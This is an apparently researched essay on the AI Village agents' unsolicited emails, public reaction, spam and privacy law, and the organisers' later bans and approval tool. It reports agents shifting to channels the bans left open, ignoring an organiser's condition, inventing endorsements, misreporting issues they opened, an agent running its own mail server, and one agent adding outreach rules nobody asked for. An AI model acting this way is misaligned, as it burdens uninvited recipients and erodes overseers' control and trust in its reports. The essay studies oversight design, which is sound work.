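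A commenter called dwohnitmok accepted crawshaw's argument and concluded that the anger was out of proportion. On that view, three people had sent thoughtless form letters to 157 recipients (157 was actually the agents' count of kind acts, not of recipients). Dwohnitmok considered this wasteful, but could hardly remember Hacker News naming every member of a small organisation over anything. Crawshaw and dwohnitmok may both be right. The organisers were responsible for the email to Pike even though none of them had decided to send him one, and Willison was objecting to that arrangement.

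### Whether a thank-you note can be worth objecting to

Several commenters thought the objections were overblown. benatkin called the message "a nice enough email" and attributed it to "nascent AI emotions". In the same thread, NitpickLawyer said relatives had sent them more meaningless emails than this one, and asked whether anyone could seriously describe a thank-you note as affecting a person without consent. Dwohnitmok added that the note contained no request, unlike most of the AI-written email in their own inbox. That difference matters because a reader can delete such a note without having to consider a request.

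One critic, polotics, replied in the thread under benatkin's comment that people who accept a small intrusion into someone's inbox are implicitly accepting larger ones later. Another, dragonwriter, said that legitimate research would not directly affect people who had not consented, and that digging a hidden address out of GitHub would be bad behaviour from a human too. Others in the main thread thought the address was hardly hidden, since programmers choose which address their commits carry and GitHub offers a substitute for those who want privacy. But a programmer who puts an address on a commit is identifying the code's author, not inviting mail from strangers.

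The best explanation of how a polite, accurate and short email could offend someone came from davorak, who wrote that "no one decided to say thank you to Rob Pike", so the message could not be a thank-you email. Thanks are worth something because somebody feels grateful and takes the trouble to say so. No person had felt the gratitude this email expressed, though benatkin believed the model had.

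In frontpage's copy, the critic ori_b conceded part of the point, calling the note to Pike merely insulting and saying that the real harm came from the earlier letters to charities.

### The organisers' reply

Binksmith answered Willison on Twitter. As Willison quotes the reply, it makes four points:

- The agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not really grappled with the problem.
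- The emails had probably wasted very little time.
- Pike had nevertheless had a strong negative experience, and other people's reactions were worse than the organisers would have predicted, so a guideline against unsolicited email seemed best overall.
- The organisers probably should have introduced it sooner, when the agents started emailing organisations during the poverty goal.

Hawking also quotes Binksmith as saying it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. In the thread with suralind's comment, a long-time follower of the Village defended it on similar grounds but said the outcome was painful to see.

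The first point holds for most of 2025, and inexperience explains why there was no rule in October. But the organisers published a post about the autumn's mass emails at least a month before Christmas, so inexperience doesn't explain why there was still no rule in December.

Tekofsky's review of the year is more critical of the organisers than Binksmith's reply. Tekofsky lists the spam among events that "could have been foreseen", but says that their severity and exact form were hard to predict. Both accounts can be true if the organisers could have expected complaints, but not such fierce ones.

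#### How much time the emails cost

Binksmith gave no figures for the time wasted, but a rough illustration supports him. Suppose that all of the roughly 150 Christmas emails reached somebody, and that each recipient spent one to two minutes opening, reading and deleting the message:

- 150 emails × 1 minute = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours
- 150 emails × 2 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

Together, the recipients would have lost less than one person's working day, though nobody has measured the real figure. It would be higher if recipients replied or stayed angry afterwards, and lower if some of the emails went unread. The public argument took much more time. One Hacker News thread about Pike's post attracted about 1,300 comments, which would have taken more than 20 hours to write at a minute each, though the commenters chose to spend that time.

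The estimate also covers only the Christmas emails. A charity that seriously considered the autumn request to adopt the benefits tool could have spent hours on it.

Even if the emails took up very little time in total, nobody asked the recipients whether they were willing to give it, and it was the organisers and their readers who learned something from the experiment. The organisers later adopted a stricter test than whether outreach took little time. In June 2026 Binksmith wrote that it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient", which agents often overestimate or fail to consider.

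The Village is also only one sender. If a hundred projects each sent Pike a single note, he would spend 100 to 200 minutes on them, and the people running each project could truthfully say it had taken a minute or two of his time.

### What the law covers

Legislators wrote the main spam laws against advertising, so most of what the agents sent fits them badly. These are readings of the published rules, as no court or regulator is known to have considered the Village:

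| Rule | Christmas thank-you emails | Autumn emails about the benefits tool and the game |
|---|---|---|
| US CAN-SPAM Act | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| UK and EU consent rules for email marketing | Probably do not apply | Arguable |
| UK and EU data protection law | Arguable | Arguable |
| Google's terms for Gmail and Workspace | Arguable | Arguable |
| GitHub's ban on using its data for unsolicited email | Plainly applies to addresses from commits | Not relevant, as far as is known |
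| US human-subjects regulations | Not binding; definition probably not met | Not binding; definition probably not met |

The CAN-SPAM Act, a US federal law passed in 2003, regulates messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, so it doesn't cover a thank-you note. It probably doesn't cover emails about the benefits tool and the puzzle game either, because both were free and came from a charity's experiment, though the act has no general exemption for non-profits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's emails to supposed influencers are the clearest case for applying the act, because the merchandise shops of summer 2025 were commercial, but all of those emails went to a domain that did not exist. Pike appears to have been in Australia, where the Spam Act also covers only commercial messages.

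In any case, CAN-SPAM does not require consent. An advertiser may email strangers until they opt out, if the message has honest headers and an honest subject line, identifies itself as an advertisement, gives a postal address and offers a working way to unsubscribe. The notice at the foot of the agents' Christmas email to Pike had neither a postal address nor an unsubscribe link. The act also increases the penalties for unlawful commercial email sent to addresses that software has generated by combining names, letters or numbers. The agents had found many of the addresses they used in the autumn in much the same way.

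Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive and the UK regulations based on it, a sender needs an individual's consent before emailing them direct marketing, with an exception for existing customers. The UK regulator counts a charity's promotion of its own aims as marketing. On that reading, the agents would have needed consent to promote their game to a podcast host or freelance journalist in Britain, but not to a company or an incorporated charity. A thank-you note with a link to the Village under the signature is hard to describe as marketing.

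Data protection law applies whether or not an email is marketing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, a person's name and email address are personal data even if anyone can find them online. It is arguable whether these laws apply to a US charity. They cover organisations that work through an office or other stable base in Europe. They also cover organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. A free benefits tool might count as a service, but a thank-you note would not.

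If the law did apply, Sage would need a legal basis for using each address. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which would require Sage to weigh its purposes against the recipient's rights and expectations. Sage would also have to tell people where it had found their address, no later than the first message. The email to Pike did not mention the commit where the agent had found his address. Sage would need a separate justification for publishing the address in the Village's logs.

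### Google's and GitHub's terms

Google's acceptable use policy for Workspace forbids unsolicited bulk commercial email, which doesn't describe the Christmas notes well. Its broader Gmail policies forbid spam in general and warn senders that recipients may have a different idea of what is unwanted. They also forbid using Gmail to distribute people's addresses without their consent. The Village did publish addresses, but on its own website, so that rule may not apply.

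It is also unclear what counts as bulk. Google's technical guidelines use the term for senders of about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and the agents sent about 150 emails in a week. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, sets no such threshold. Kgomo explains in *When the Senders Are Machines* that Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk, however useful the content sounds. Bulk mail used to be easy to recognise because everybody got the same text. An agent can send many differently worded messages for the same purpose, so a recipient who sees only one cannot tell whether it belongs to a campaign.

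GitHub's acceptable use policies are much clearer. They forbid using information from the site to send unsolicited emails to its users, however the sender obtained it. Taking Pike's address from a commit and emailing him plainly broke this rule, even if the address was visible and the message was kind.

GitHub's terms of service also allow accounts run by software, but only if a human accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the software does. crawshaw said something similar about the email account.

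### Whether the recipients were research subjects

Dragonwriter's objection about consent is based on a standard from research on people, which in the United States is a regulation known as the Common Rule. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts with to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

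The regulation applies to research that federal agencies carry out or fund, and the Village's known funders are private. Even if it applied, its definitions would probably exclude the people who got the emails, because the organisers were studying the agents. The kindness goal makes this less certain, because the agents were asked to find out whether each recipient appreciated the act, and the Village stores the replies. A researcher who analysed those replies to learn how people react to email from an AI would be studying the people as well. The agents' survey in September 2025 was a much clearer case of studying people, since its whole purpose was to collect and analyse their answers.

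An earlier study shows that emails can harm recipients even when the research falls outside the definition of human-subjects research. In 2021 researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites respond to requests under European and Californian privacy law by sending site owners automated emails in the names of invented people. Some cited the Californian law and its 45-day deadline for a reply. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the study was not human-subjects research because it concerned the practices of websites. Many owners took the emails as legal threats, and some sought legal advice.

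In December 2021 Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton computer scientist who led the study, apologised and stopped the emails. The team also promised to delete the replies and to tell recipients that they could ignore the original message.

The agents' Christmas emails disclosed that an AI had written them and did not threaten anybody, so each probably did less harm than a Princeton message. But the Princeton team did more to repair the damage than the Village is known to have done for the charities that received false claims. In both cases, the researchers were interested in something other than the recipients, which made it easy to overlook the trouble the emails would cause them.

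### Agents from other projects, August and September 2026

In late summer 2026, agents with no known connection to the Village were writing to researchers, journalists and founders. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* and IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Reportedly Emailing Human Researchers To Discuss Their Own Consciousness* (2026), published within five days of each other in early September, describe unsolicited emails to people whose work concerns AI systems and machine consciousness.

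Many of the documented emails came from iLands, a platform on which people set up agents that look for paid work and can spend what they earn on the computing they need to keep running. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who writes about AI consciousness, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most asked for money, as a donation or in exchange for work. At one to two minutes each, reading them would have taken Sebo 40 to 80 minutes. Four people who received as many would together have lost about as much time that week as all the recipients in the Village illustration.

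Nobody seems to have planned to send Sebo dozens of messages. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to him and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was just as real. The platform added an unsubscribe option, and Tang said it was considering limits on how often agents could write and checks to stop several of them contacting the same person.

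Staff at the news site Futurism also received more than a dozen such emails over six weeks, according to *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026). One agent, whose profile picture looked like a child, described finding work as a "survival mechanic". The writer Ernie Smith received more than a dozen in three days, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Many offered to do research for around $25, which Smith found insulting because he is a freelancer who needs that kind of work himself. Messages that sell a service are commercial, so the CAN-SPAM Act fits these emails much better than it fits the Village's thank-you notes.

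Some of the emails were quite well targeted. The first one Smith describes corrected a popular myth on his website's error page. Kgomo, who makes a publishing tool, got one from an agent that criticised how he positioned the tool against its competitors and offered to write him a memo. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and said that he was free to refuse. Kgomo argues that better messages may make the problem worse, because he can reject an irrelevant pitch at once but has to think about a plausible criticism of his own work. A rule that judges emails one at a time by their value to the recipient may not solve this, because each email could pass and together they could still take up the recipient's morning.

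The iLands emails came from many agents but a single company. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) gives better evidence about separate projects, because it reproduces two emails from agents that appear to be unrelated. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, suspects that the models learned from their training data that he is someone to write to about security problems. If so, agents that have never been in contact could keep choosing the same few well-known people. The Village's Christmas recipients fit this idea, since two of its agents separately thought of Torvalds and Eich.

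One of Schneier's correspondents, an agent based on Claude that called itself Tenner, had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It reported that it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain or giving a phone number, and that other servers had accepted six of its seven messages. An agent that can do this does not need a Gmail account, so Google's terms would not restrain it. Tenner also complained that websites blocked it whether or not it said it was an AI, which gives agents a reason to hide that they are AIs.

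These cases don't show how common such email is. As Kgomo points out, they don't show how many people the agents wrote to or how many were glad to hear from them. Journalists and academics also have public addresses and are more likely than most people to write about what they receive. But the cases show that such emails can pile up, which Binksmith's estimate left out, at least for people who are easy to find and work on subjects agents write about.

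Koebler confirmed that the new link in iLands emails lets a recipient refuse mail from every agent on the platform at once, which works because those agents share an operator. Someone who also gets mail from Tenner, the Village and other people's agents has to refuse each of them separately.

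## Forbidding unsolicited contact by instruction, December 2025 to April 2026

The organisers first tried to end the unwanted emails by telling the agents to stop. When the agents began work at 18:00 UTC on Friday 26 December 2025, Binksmith told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Within the hour Binksmith extended the ban to GitHub, and in April 2026 to other websites. After each change the agents turned to channels that the wording had left open:

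| Date | What Binksmith told the agents not to do | Where they turned next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025, 18:00 | Email anyone who had not contacted them first | Contributions to open-source software |
| 26 December 2025, 18:37 | Send pull requests or comments on GitHub | A request form; in later goals, articles, sign-up forms and forum comments |
| Early April 2026 | Post on websites that had shown no interest in having them | Sites that they thought welcomed AI agents |

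According to Binksmith's reply to Willison, the first instruction reached the agents through both an update to their prompt and a message. An agent sees the system prompt at every step, so a rule placed there doesn't depend on the agent remembering to write it down. The message dealt with the more immediate problem that the agents' notes that morning were full of unfinished thank-you campaigns. Since AI Digest withholds the full prompts, outsiders may be unable to check exactly what the agents read.

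The rule mentioned email, and the agents soon turned to open-source projects as another way to be kind to strangers. According to AI Digest, they had already begun preparing contributions when Binksmith added GitHub to the ban at 18:37. The new plan could easily have taken up more of each recipient's time than the emails. The maintainer of a project has to read and test a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and then accept it or explain why not, which takes far longer than deleting a thank-you note.

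An agent could reasonably have thought that pull requests were welcome, because many open-source projects invite contributions from anyone, and fixing bugs on GitHub had been part of the kindness goal since its first day, with no complaint on record. Binksmith's extension made no exception for projects that wanted pull requests, so it probably also prevented some useful fixes.

### The consent guide and the request form

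The agents stopped again, and two minutes after the second instruction several were writing a guide called "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness". "Pull-based" meant helping only people who ask for help. GPT-5.1 wrote that kindness nobody can decline is "just pressure with a smile". The guide had technical appendices and a decision tree for judging whether a kind act was a good idea.

At 20:17 UTC a member of the public, Atlas Goldberg, suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help. Goldberg had contacted Claude Opus 4.5 about an interview, so the rule allowed the agents to respond. The agents built a web form with consent boxes and a limit on how often it could be used. At 20:59 they sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval, and they watched their mailbox while they finished the form.

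No answer came before the Village closed for the day, about an hour later. The agents left themselves handover notes for day 270, which was a Saturday. On the Monday the organisers gave them a different goal, and the form apparently never opened.

The agents' waiting for Binksmith is better evidence of restraint than the guide, because neither instruction prohibited a web form and the agents had published many websites without asking. The guide may have had no effect. Kozobarich observes that agents in the Village write lessons-learned documents and later rediscover the same lessons, and that they don't direct new agents to their onboarding guides.

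Binksmith reported that day that the agents were "switching their approach completely". In AI Digest's summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised how quickly and thoughtfully the agents did this, a group that included the same model. The agents stopped at once when an organiser plainly told them to, but the goal had only four hours left, they had just read two complaints, and the organisers were watching them closely.

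The same agents had spent the previous four days disregarding Binksmith's condition that recipients confirm their appreciation. A ban on email may be easier to follow, since an agent can comply by doing nothing. Even so, one of the main findings Tekofsky lists for 2025 is that agents' habits overrode explicit instructions over time. OpenAI's models, for example, abandoned their assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets. A goal that gave the agents a reason to break the rule would test it better than one afternoon did.

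### An instruction or a technical block

Willison at first thought changing the prompt was a poor substitute for disabling the agents' Workspace accounts. He later accepted that some instruction was needed, because an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for free webmail.

That is a good argument for having an instruction, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. The Christmas agents used Gmail because it was available, and nobody had given them a rule to evade. A block on outgoing mail would stop an agent that forgot or misread the rule. To get around the block, an agent would have to open another account, often by passing a CAPTCHA or giving a phone number, and the logs would record each step. The organisers could then tell a careless agent from one determined to send email.

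The protection this offers depends on the agents' abilities. In 2025 many of them could not get through a sign-up page. By the summer of 2026, Tenner, the agent that corresponded with Schneier, had set up its own mail server.

The organisers could also have blocked outgoing mail without closing the accounts. Workspace administrators can set rules that apply only to outgoing messages, for example rejecting any sent to an address outside an approved list. The agents could still have received confirmation emails and used "Sign in with Google". To let the agents reply to people who wrote to them first, staff would have had to add each person to the list, which would have been little work in a week when few people wrote.

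But blocking Gmail would not have kept the agents off GitHub, which they turned to within 37 minutes. Each channel needs its own block, while a one-sentence instruction can cover every channel by stating its purpose, such as not taking up the time of people who haven't asked to hear from an AI. The December instructions made little use of this advantage. They listed channels one at a time and left the agents free to use any channel not on the list.

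Agents can also follow an instruction too strictly. The organisers report in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* that in summer 2026 the GPT-5.6 agents began restricting their outreach more than their prompts required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with its own rules against bothering or messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. Nobody has traced these rules to the December instruction. They may have grown through Luna's own notes, as the claim about Heifer did. A mail filter applies the same list each time, so it cannot become stricter in this way.

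### IP addresses in the museum

After Christmas, the agents' goal was to create a digital museum of 2025. This required no contact with anyone, so it barely tested the rule, but it showed that agents could cause trouble just by publishing. AI Digest recounts that the agents first put their exhibits online through localtunnel, which asked visitors for an IP address as a password. The agents therefore had a reason to share the addresses with visitors.

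On 30 December the agents found that DeepSeek-V3.2's exhibit displayed one of these addresses. Several of them tried to remove it but could not get into the page's editor. GPT-5.1 published a corrected version minutes before the Village closed for the day.

On New Year's Day Claude Haiku 4.5 published a backup copy of the museum on GitHub Pages, GitHub's free web hosting, which exposed the addresses of five agents. The agents thought they had fixed this too, but when they scanned the site the next morning, the addresses were still there. Haiku 4.5 then removed them.

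Nobody is known to have exploited the leak. An attacker with an IP address knows which computer to target but still needs a way in, and these computers were logged in to the agents' email. The organisers remove server addresses from the dataset they share with researchers, but AI Digest's own summary of the museum goal prints the address from DeepSeek's exhibit in full.

The December rule governed whom the agents could write to, so it did not apply to any of this. Because the agents habitually checked one another's pages, they discovered that the reported fix had failed.

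### The park cleanup

AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes a goal that required help from strangers. On 9 February 2026 the organisers gave the agents five days to find people willing to pick up litter, but the agents were not allowed to email anyone who had not written to them first.

The agents chose two parks based on complaints to city hotlines. Devoe Park in the Bronx was in a postcode area with 260 litter complaints, apparently the most in New York. Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco was where the agents had held their story event in 2025. They asked for human helpers at both parks and got no response. They also planned to promote the cleanups from two Twitter accounts that turned out not to exist or not to be visible. They spent hours on a sign-up form because none of them could work out which agent owned it.

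Their articles did better. One of the three people who signed up for San Francisco said a piece on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Alice, who used the name bearsharktopus-dev, offered to spread the word on Tumblr and later organised a group of four for the Bronx. Before either event, she cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent the agents photographs and a report. She wrote on Tumblr that the project felt like "what I've always wanted AI to be".

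Seven weeks earlier, Pike had called agents from the same project "vile machines". Alice and Pike probably had very different views of AI to begin with, but Alice had also found the project herself and chosen to join in.

Thirteen people had signed up by the Friday, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. In the spring of 2025, the agents had emailed venues and found eight real sign-ups two days before their event. The 2026 agents found volunteers without cold emails, but they were also more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that public articles work better than email.

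#### A wrong address

The rule did not protect people who acted on what the agents published. On 12 February, two days before the cleanup, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that all the Devoe Park documents gave an address at Fort Independence Park, three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files. They also found that the calendar file showed the wrong date, a mistake they had already fixed once. Without those corrections, ten people who had chosen to take part might have gone to the wrong park or on the wrong day.

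The agents made a similar mistake the following week while writing about the project. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* records that Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article with an invented quotation about waterways and green corridors, attributed to Bryn Sparks, a reader who had commented on the agents' Substack. Opus 4.5 noticed the error before publishing and rewrote the draft with quotations it had checked. The Claude agents that made up endorsements in the autumn had not made such a correction, but one corrected draft doesn't show that the agents had stopped making things up.

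#### Who had contacted whom

The cleanup also raised a question about what the rule meant by contact. People who filled in the sign-up form presumably expected a confirmation, which the agents sent by email. It is less clear whether the agents could have invited the same people to another cleanup a month later, or whether a message to one agent allowed all the others to write back. The December emails were even harder to classify, because Laurie Blake had sent the agents a friendly reply, but only after they wrote to her.

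The agents postponed the San Francisco event because they had few volunteers and the city's parks department told them it needed three to four weeks' notice. AI Digest writes that the department "responded", so somebody had presumably written to it, though the summary gives no details. An agent that emailed the department would have broken the literal wording of the rule. But city offices exist partly to answer such questions, and bringing a group to a public park without asking would have been worse. A ban on unsolicited email needs an exception for offices that handle public enquiries, unless a person can approve each message.

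### Issues on other people's projects

On 23 March 2026 Tekofsky asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. By then many people were running their own agents with software such as OpenClaw. The kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), leaves the method entirely to the Village agents and doesn't mention the people who run the outside agents.

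Within half an hour the agents had listed themselves in several directories and reported opening more than 20 issues on other projects' GitHub pages. An issue is a public post, normally used to report a fault or ask for a feature. GitHub notifies the project's maintainers of it, so a message meant for an AI agent could reach its developer's inbox. The December extension was made because pull requests and comments take up maintainers' time. Issues do so in the same way, though the extension did not strictly cover them.

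The summary of the goal mentions no objection from the organisers and no complaints from maintainers. Some of the projects were interested, and the developers or agents behind CogniRelay, a memory system for agents, accepted Claude Opus 4.5 as a test subject. The other projects may have welcomed the contact or ignored it.

The agents then discovered that some of the issues they had reported creating did not exist, and they had to go through more than 30 attempts at outreach to find out which were real. They had therefore disturbed fewer people than they believed. Because the agents' reports were unreliable, the organisers could not have enforced the rule by asking them whom they had contacted.

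Claude Opus 4.6 found a more suitable channel in a public registry of 50 agents that accept messages through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. It began talking to some of these agents that day. Someone who lists an agent in such a registry has invited other agents to write to it, which people with projects on GitHub may not have done. However, only about 30% of the 96 or more agents that the Village eventually found in registries had a working address.

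#### Quarantined mail

During the same week, the agents tried to send a comment on AI identity to NIST, the US standards agency, but email quarantines and website errors stopped them. A Claude agent and its human companion, known as Hermes and Carla, then helped them submit it. This was harmless, since government agencies routinely take public comments, but it shows another limit of blocking Gmail, because agents with friends outside can ask them to pass messages on.

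It was also the second mention of quarantined mail in two months. In February filters had held back many of the agents' confirmations to park volunteers. Mail systems seldom notify senders when they hold incoming messages, so the agents' knowledge of the quarantines suggests a filter on the Village's own accounts. The organisers have not described one. If it existed, the rule no longer relied on instruction alone, and the filter may partly explain the absence of new complaints about email.

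### Public posts during the 2026 fundraiser

At the beginning of April the agents were raising money for Doctors Without Borders, and they could reach strangers without email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) followed with two progress reports, announcing $65 from two donors on 3 April and $115 from three on 7 April. Both reports came from an account labelled as a bot, and both ended up with negative scores. Someone replied that the comments were promotional and might count as spam, and asked the agents to read the forum's norms.

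The December instructions did not prohibit these comments. A forum comment is easier to ignore than an email, and readers can vote it down. But the forum's members had not asked for appeals from AI agents, and its moderators have to deal with these appeals.

Binksmith closed this gap within days. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), a later update, quotes the new directive, which barred unsolicited outreach to humans, including "posting to websites that haven't expressed their interest in you posting there". Judging by the donation totals, Gemini wrote the update between 7 and 10 April. Gemini cancelled a campaign on IndieHackers, a forum for people building small businesses, and listed Hacker News and the Effective Altruism Forum as off limits. The moderators of Hashnode, a blogging site, had deleted one of Gemini's posts for breaking their guidelines.

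The new wording was much better because it covered contact with people in general and no longer depended on a list of channels, but it left the agents to decide whether a website had shown an interest in them. Gemini announced the rule on Dev.to, a site where human programmers publish articles. It considered the site "a welcoming space" but gave no evidence that Dev.to had invited it. It may have thought it was welcome because nobody had deleted its posts, much as the agents had taken silence for approval at Christmas.

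The agents also tried to reach people through other AI agents. On 10 April, an hour and a half before a fundraising deadline, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, asked other agents to "tell your human" to donate. The idea came from Minuteandone, a human supporter of the campaign. If an agent passed on the request, its owner would hear it from a program they had chosen to run and could tell to stop, but the appeal would still be unsolicited. Nobody is known to have donated this way.

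Kozobarich thinks the rules against cold contact made it harder for the agents to find donors, as did their own reluctance to open social media accounts. But the agents also put more work into proving that their donation links were trustworthy than into reaching people who might use them, so the rules don't fully explain how little they raised.

On 14 April, Binksmith introduced a tool for requesting approval, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the agents now had to ask before any proactive outreach in places including GitHub, Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum.

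## Reviewing each message before it is sent: the approval tool since April 2026

Under the December ban and its April extension, the agents decided whether their messages to strangers and websites were welcome. The approval tool gave that decision to the organisers. Since 14 April 2026 (village day 378), an agent that wants to write to someone who has not written first has had to submit the message and wait for an answer.

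### The test and the exemptions

The agent names the recipient and supplies the text, and an organiser approves or denies the request. In June 2026 Binksmith described the approval rule as covering real people and "human-centered websites", so a Reddit post needs approval even though it has no single recipient. The organisers approve outreach only if they expect it to provide substantial value to the human who receives it. They introduced the tool because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it.

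An accurate message can still fail this test. The Christmas email to Pike contained no known errors, but it gave him nothing he could use.

Agents don't need approval to answer people who contacted them, or to write to AIs outside the Village. Three messages modelled on earlier episodes illustrate how the rule would work, but the decisions on them are guesses because the organisers have published no worked examples.

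| Message | Needs approval? | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email asking a charity to adopt the benefits website | Yes | Denial |
| Reply to a volunteer who offers to host an event | No | None needed |
| Fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum | Yes | Doubtful for a first appeal, denial for progress reports |

A reviewer can't always judge a message's value without checking its facts. An agent that wanted to email GiveDirectly about the benefits website would probably argue that the site helps families in poverty. The organiser would have to ask what the charity's staff would gain from a website with no recorded users. If the draft claimed that Heifer had already adopted the site, the organiser would also need to check whether this was true, because the false endorsement is what would make the email look valuable.

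Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still answer a volunteer like Schiavo, who hosted the park event in 2025, without asking for approval. But nobody would check the reply for promises that might not be kept, such as the promised guide that never arrived.

The forum post is the hardest of the three. Some readers of a forum about effective giving might have found Claude Sonnet 4.6's first appeal worth knowing about. The progress reports from Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) were less useful to them, and readers voted these down to about −8 and −4, even in an open thread for miscellaneous comments. All of these posts predate the tool. An organiser who knew the forum could probably have predicted its members' reactions.

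### What happens after a denial

When the organisers deny a request, the software prompts the agent not to go ahead, but Binksmith mentions no technical block. The agent keeps its Gmail account and browser and apparently sends approved messages itself, so it could send something different from the text the organisers read. A mail quarantine, an option the organisers had in 2025, would have held the actual message.

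The rule therefore still depends partly on the agents' compliance, but it requires less judgement than the earlier bans did, because an agent only has to notice that it is about to contact a human who hasn't written first and ask for approval.

AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that one agent studied how well instructions work in the Village by analyzing 17 months of logs. The agent found that 1,574 automated nudges in the chat had no lasting effect, but a single edit to the agents' standing prompt raised their use of comments marked with a # from 0% to 78% in three days. This suggests that agents are more likely to follow a rule they see at every step than a reminder they see once. But giving up a message may slow an agent's progress on its goal, whereas using a # does not. And if agents obeyed a ban on unsolicited contact only 78% of the time, many such messages would still be sent.

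According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, one agent refused to post messages for colleagues whose approvals said "only I may send". It evidently understood that an approval applied to a particular sender as well as a particular text. But the same agent once made a whole code repository public when it had permission for only a single upload, and acknowledged the mistake.

### The 2026 fundraiser

The organisers introduced the tool when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were midway through their fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest reports that a bug lost every request the agents submitted on the first day. Tekofsky fixed the bug the next day and urged the agents to do more than post links.

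Approvals were also slow after that, according to a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as one of the fundraising agents that had to wait. Nobody has published response times.

On the day the tool arrived, Binksmith also corrected the total the agents were trying to beat. The 2025 fundraiser had raised $1,984, but they had thought it raised $232, a figure they had found on a single donation page. On 10 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro had announced that they had beaten the $232, with $235 from six supporters. When Binksmith corrected them they had $300, less than a sixth of the real total.

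The agents spent much of the remaining time making things people could find for themselves. They made a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. Minuteandone, their most active human supporter, suggested making a game and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't do.

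Minuteandone objected to one of these creations, a thank-you letter generator, saying it felt like lying because the thanks didn't come from the agents and weren't personal. Hacker News readers had said much the same about the note to Pike. The generator was on the agents' own website, which the approval rule does not appear to cover, so the problem went unnoticed until a supporter raised it.

The agents focused on promoting the campaign to other AIs partly out of habit, according to Tekofsky, since they had just spent a week contacting agents outside the Village. Other AIs were also the only audience the rules let them approach without asking for approval. The effort was not entirely wasted, since a donor called AliKelDev, who gave near the end, was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

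The campaign closed with $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30 each.

### Why they raised less than in 2025

More capable agents had raised about a quarter as much money. Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow along, and the audience had been the main source of donations in 2025. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and by 2026 many people used agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AIs was less novel. Kozobarich's explanation is that the rules against cold contact made donors harder to reach, and both explanations could be true. The agents' mistake about their target may also have mattered, because for the first part of the campaign they were trying to raise only about $250.

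The loss of the audience probably explains more than the restrictions on outreach do. In 2025 the agents gained very little from approaching strangers directly, so a rule against it should have done them little harm. But the rule also restricted public posts, which had worked better. An appeal on a busy forum can attract people who then watch the project and donate.

Donations also fell much less than they should have if waiting for approvals had been the main obstacle. The agents took about two weeks to raise their first $300, then raised another $210 after the tool arrived, in a campaign that continued until at least 22 April. This is only limited evidence, because Binksmith had already restricted posts on other people's websites the week before the tool arrived. The agents also learned their real target on the day they got the tool, and the new videos and games that followed may have made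 up for some of the lost outreach.

Comparing the two years cannot separate these causes because they all changed together, and there was only one campaign each year. Tekofsky adds that the first fundraiser run by AI agents can only happen once. The organisers could run several campaigns at once, some with viewers in the chat and others with approval rules. This would help measure the effects of the chat and the rules, but it could not recreate the novelty of the first fundraiser.

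### How long the reviewing takes

Somebody has to read every request. As an illustration, suppose that each agent makes two requests a day and that an organiser needs three minutes to read and answer each one. The 27 agents of August 2026 would then need:

27 agents × 2 requests × 3 minutes = 162 minutes, or 2.7 hours a day

The time grows in proportion to the number of agents:

| Agents | Requests a day | Reviewing time a day |
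|---|---|---|
| 15 (about the number in June 2026) | 30 | 1.5 hours |
| 27 (August 2026) | 54 | 2.7 hours |
| 38 (autumn 2026) | 76 | 3.8 hours |

The last row is based on the 38 agents that AI Digest compares in its charts about Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the Village in September.

Two requests a day is an assumption, and the real number is unknown. Many agents may go for weeks without making a request. But at Christmas 2025, ten agents sent about 150 emails in four working days, nearly four per agent per day, and the working day has since doubled. At that hourly rate, 27 agents would make about 200 requests a day, which would take about ten hours to review.

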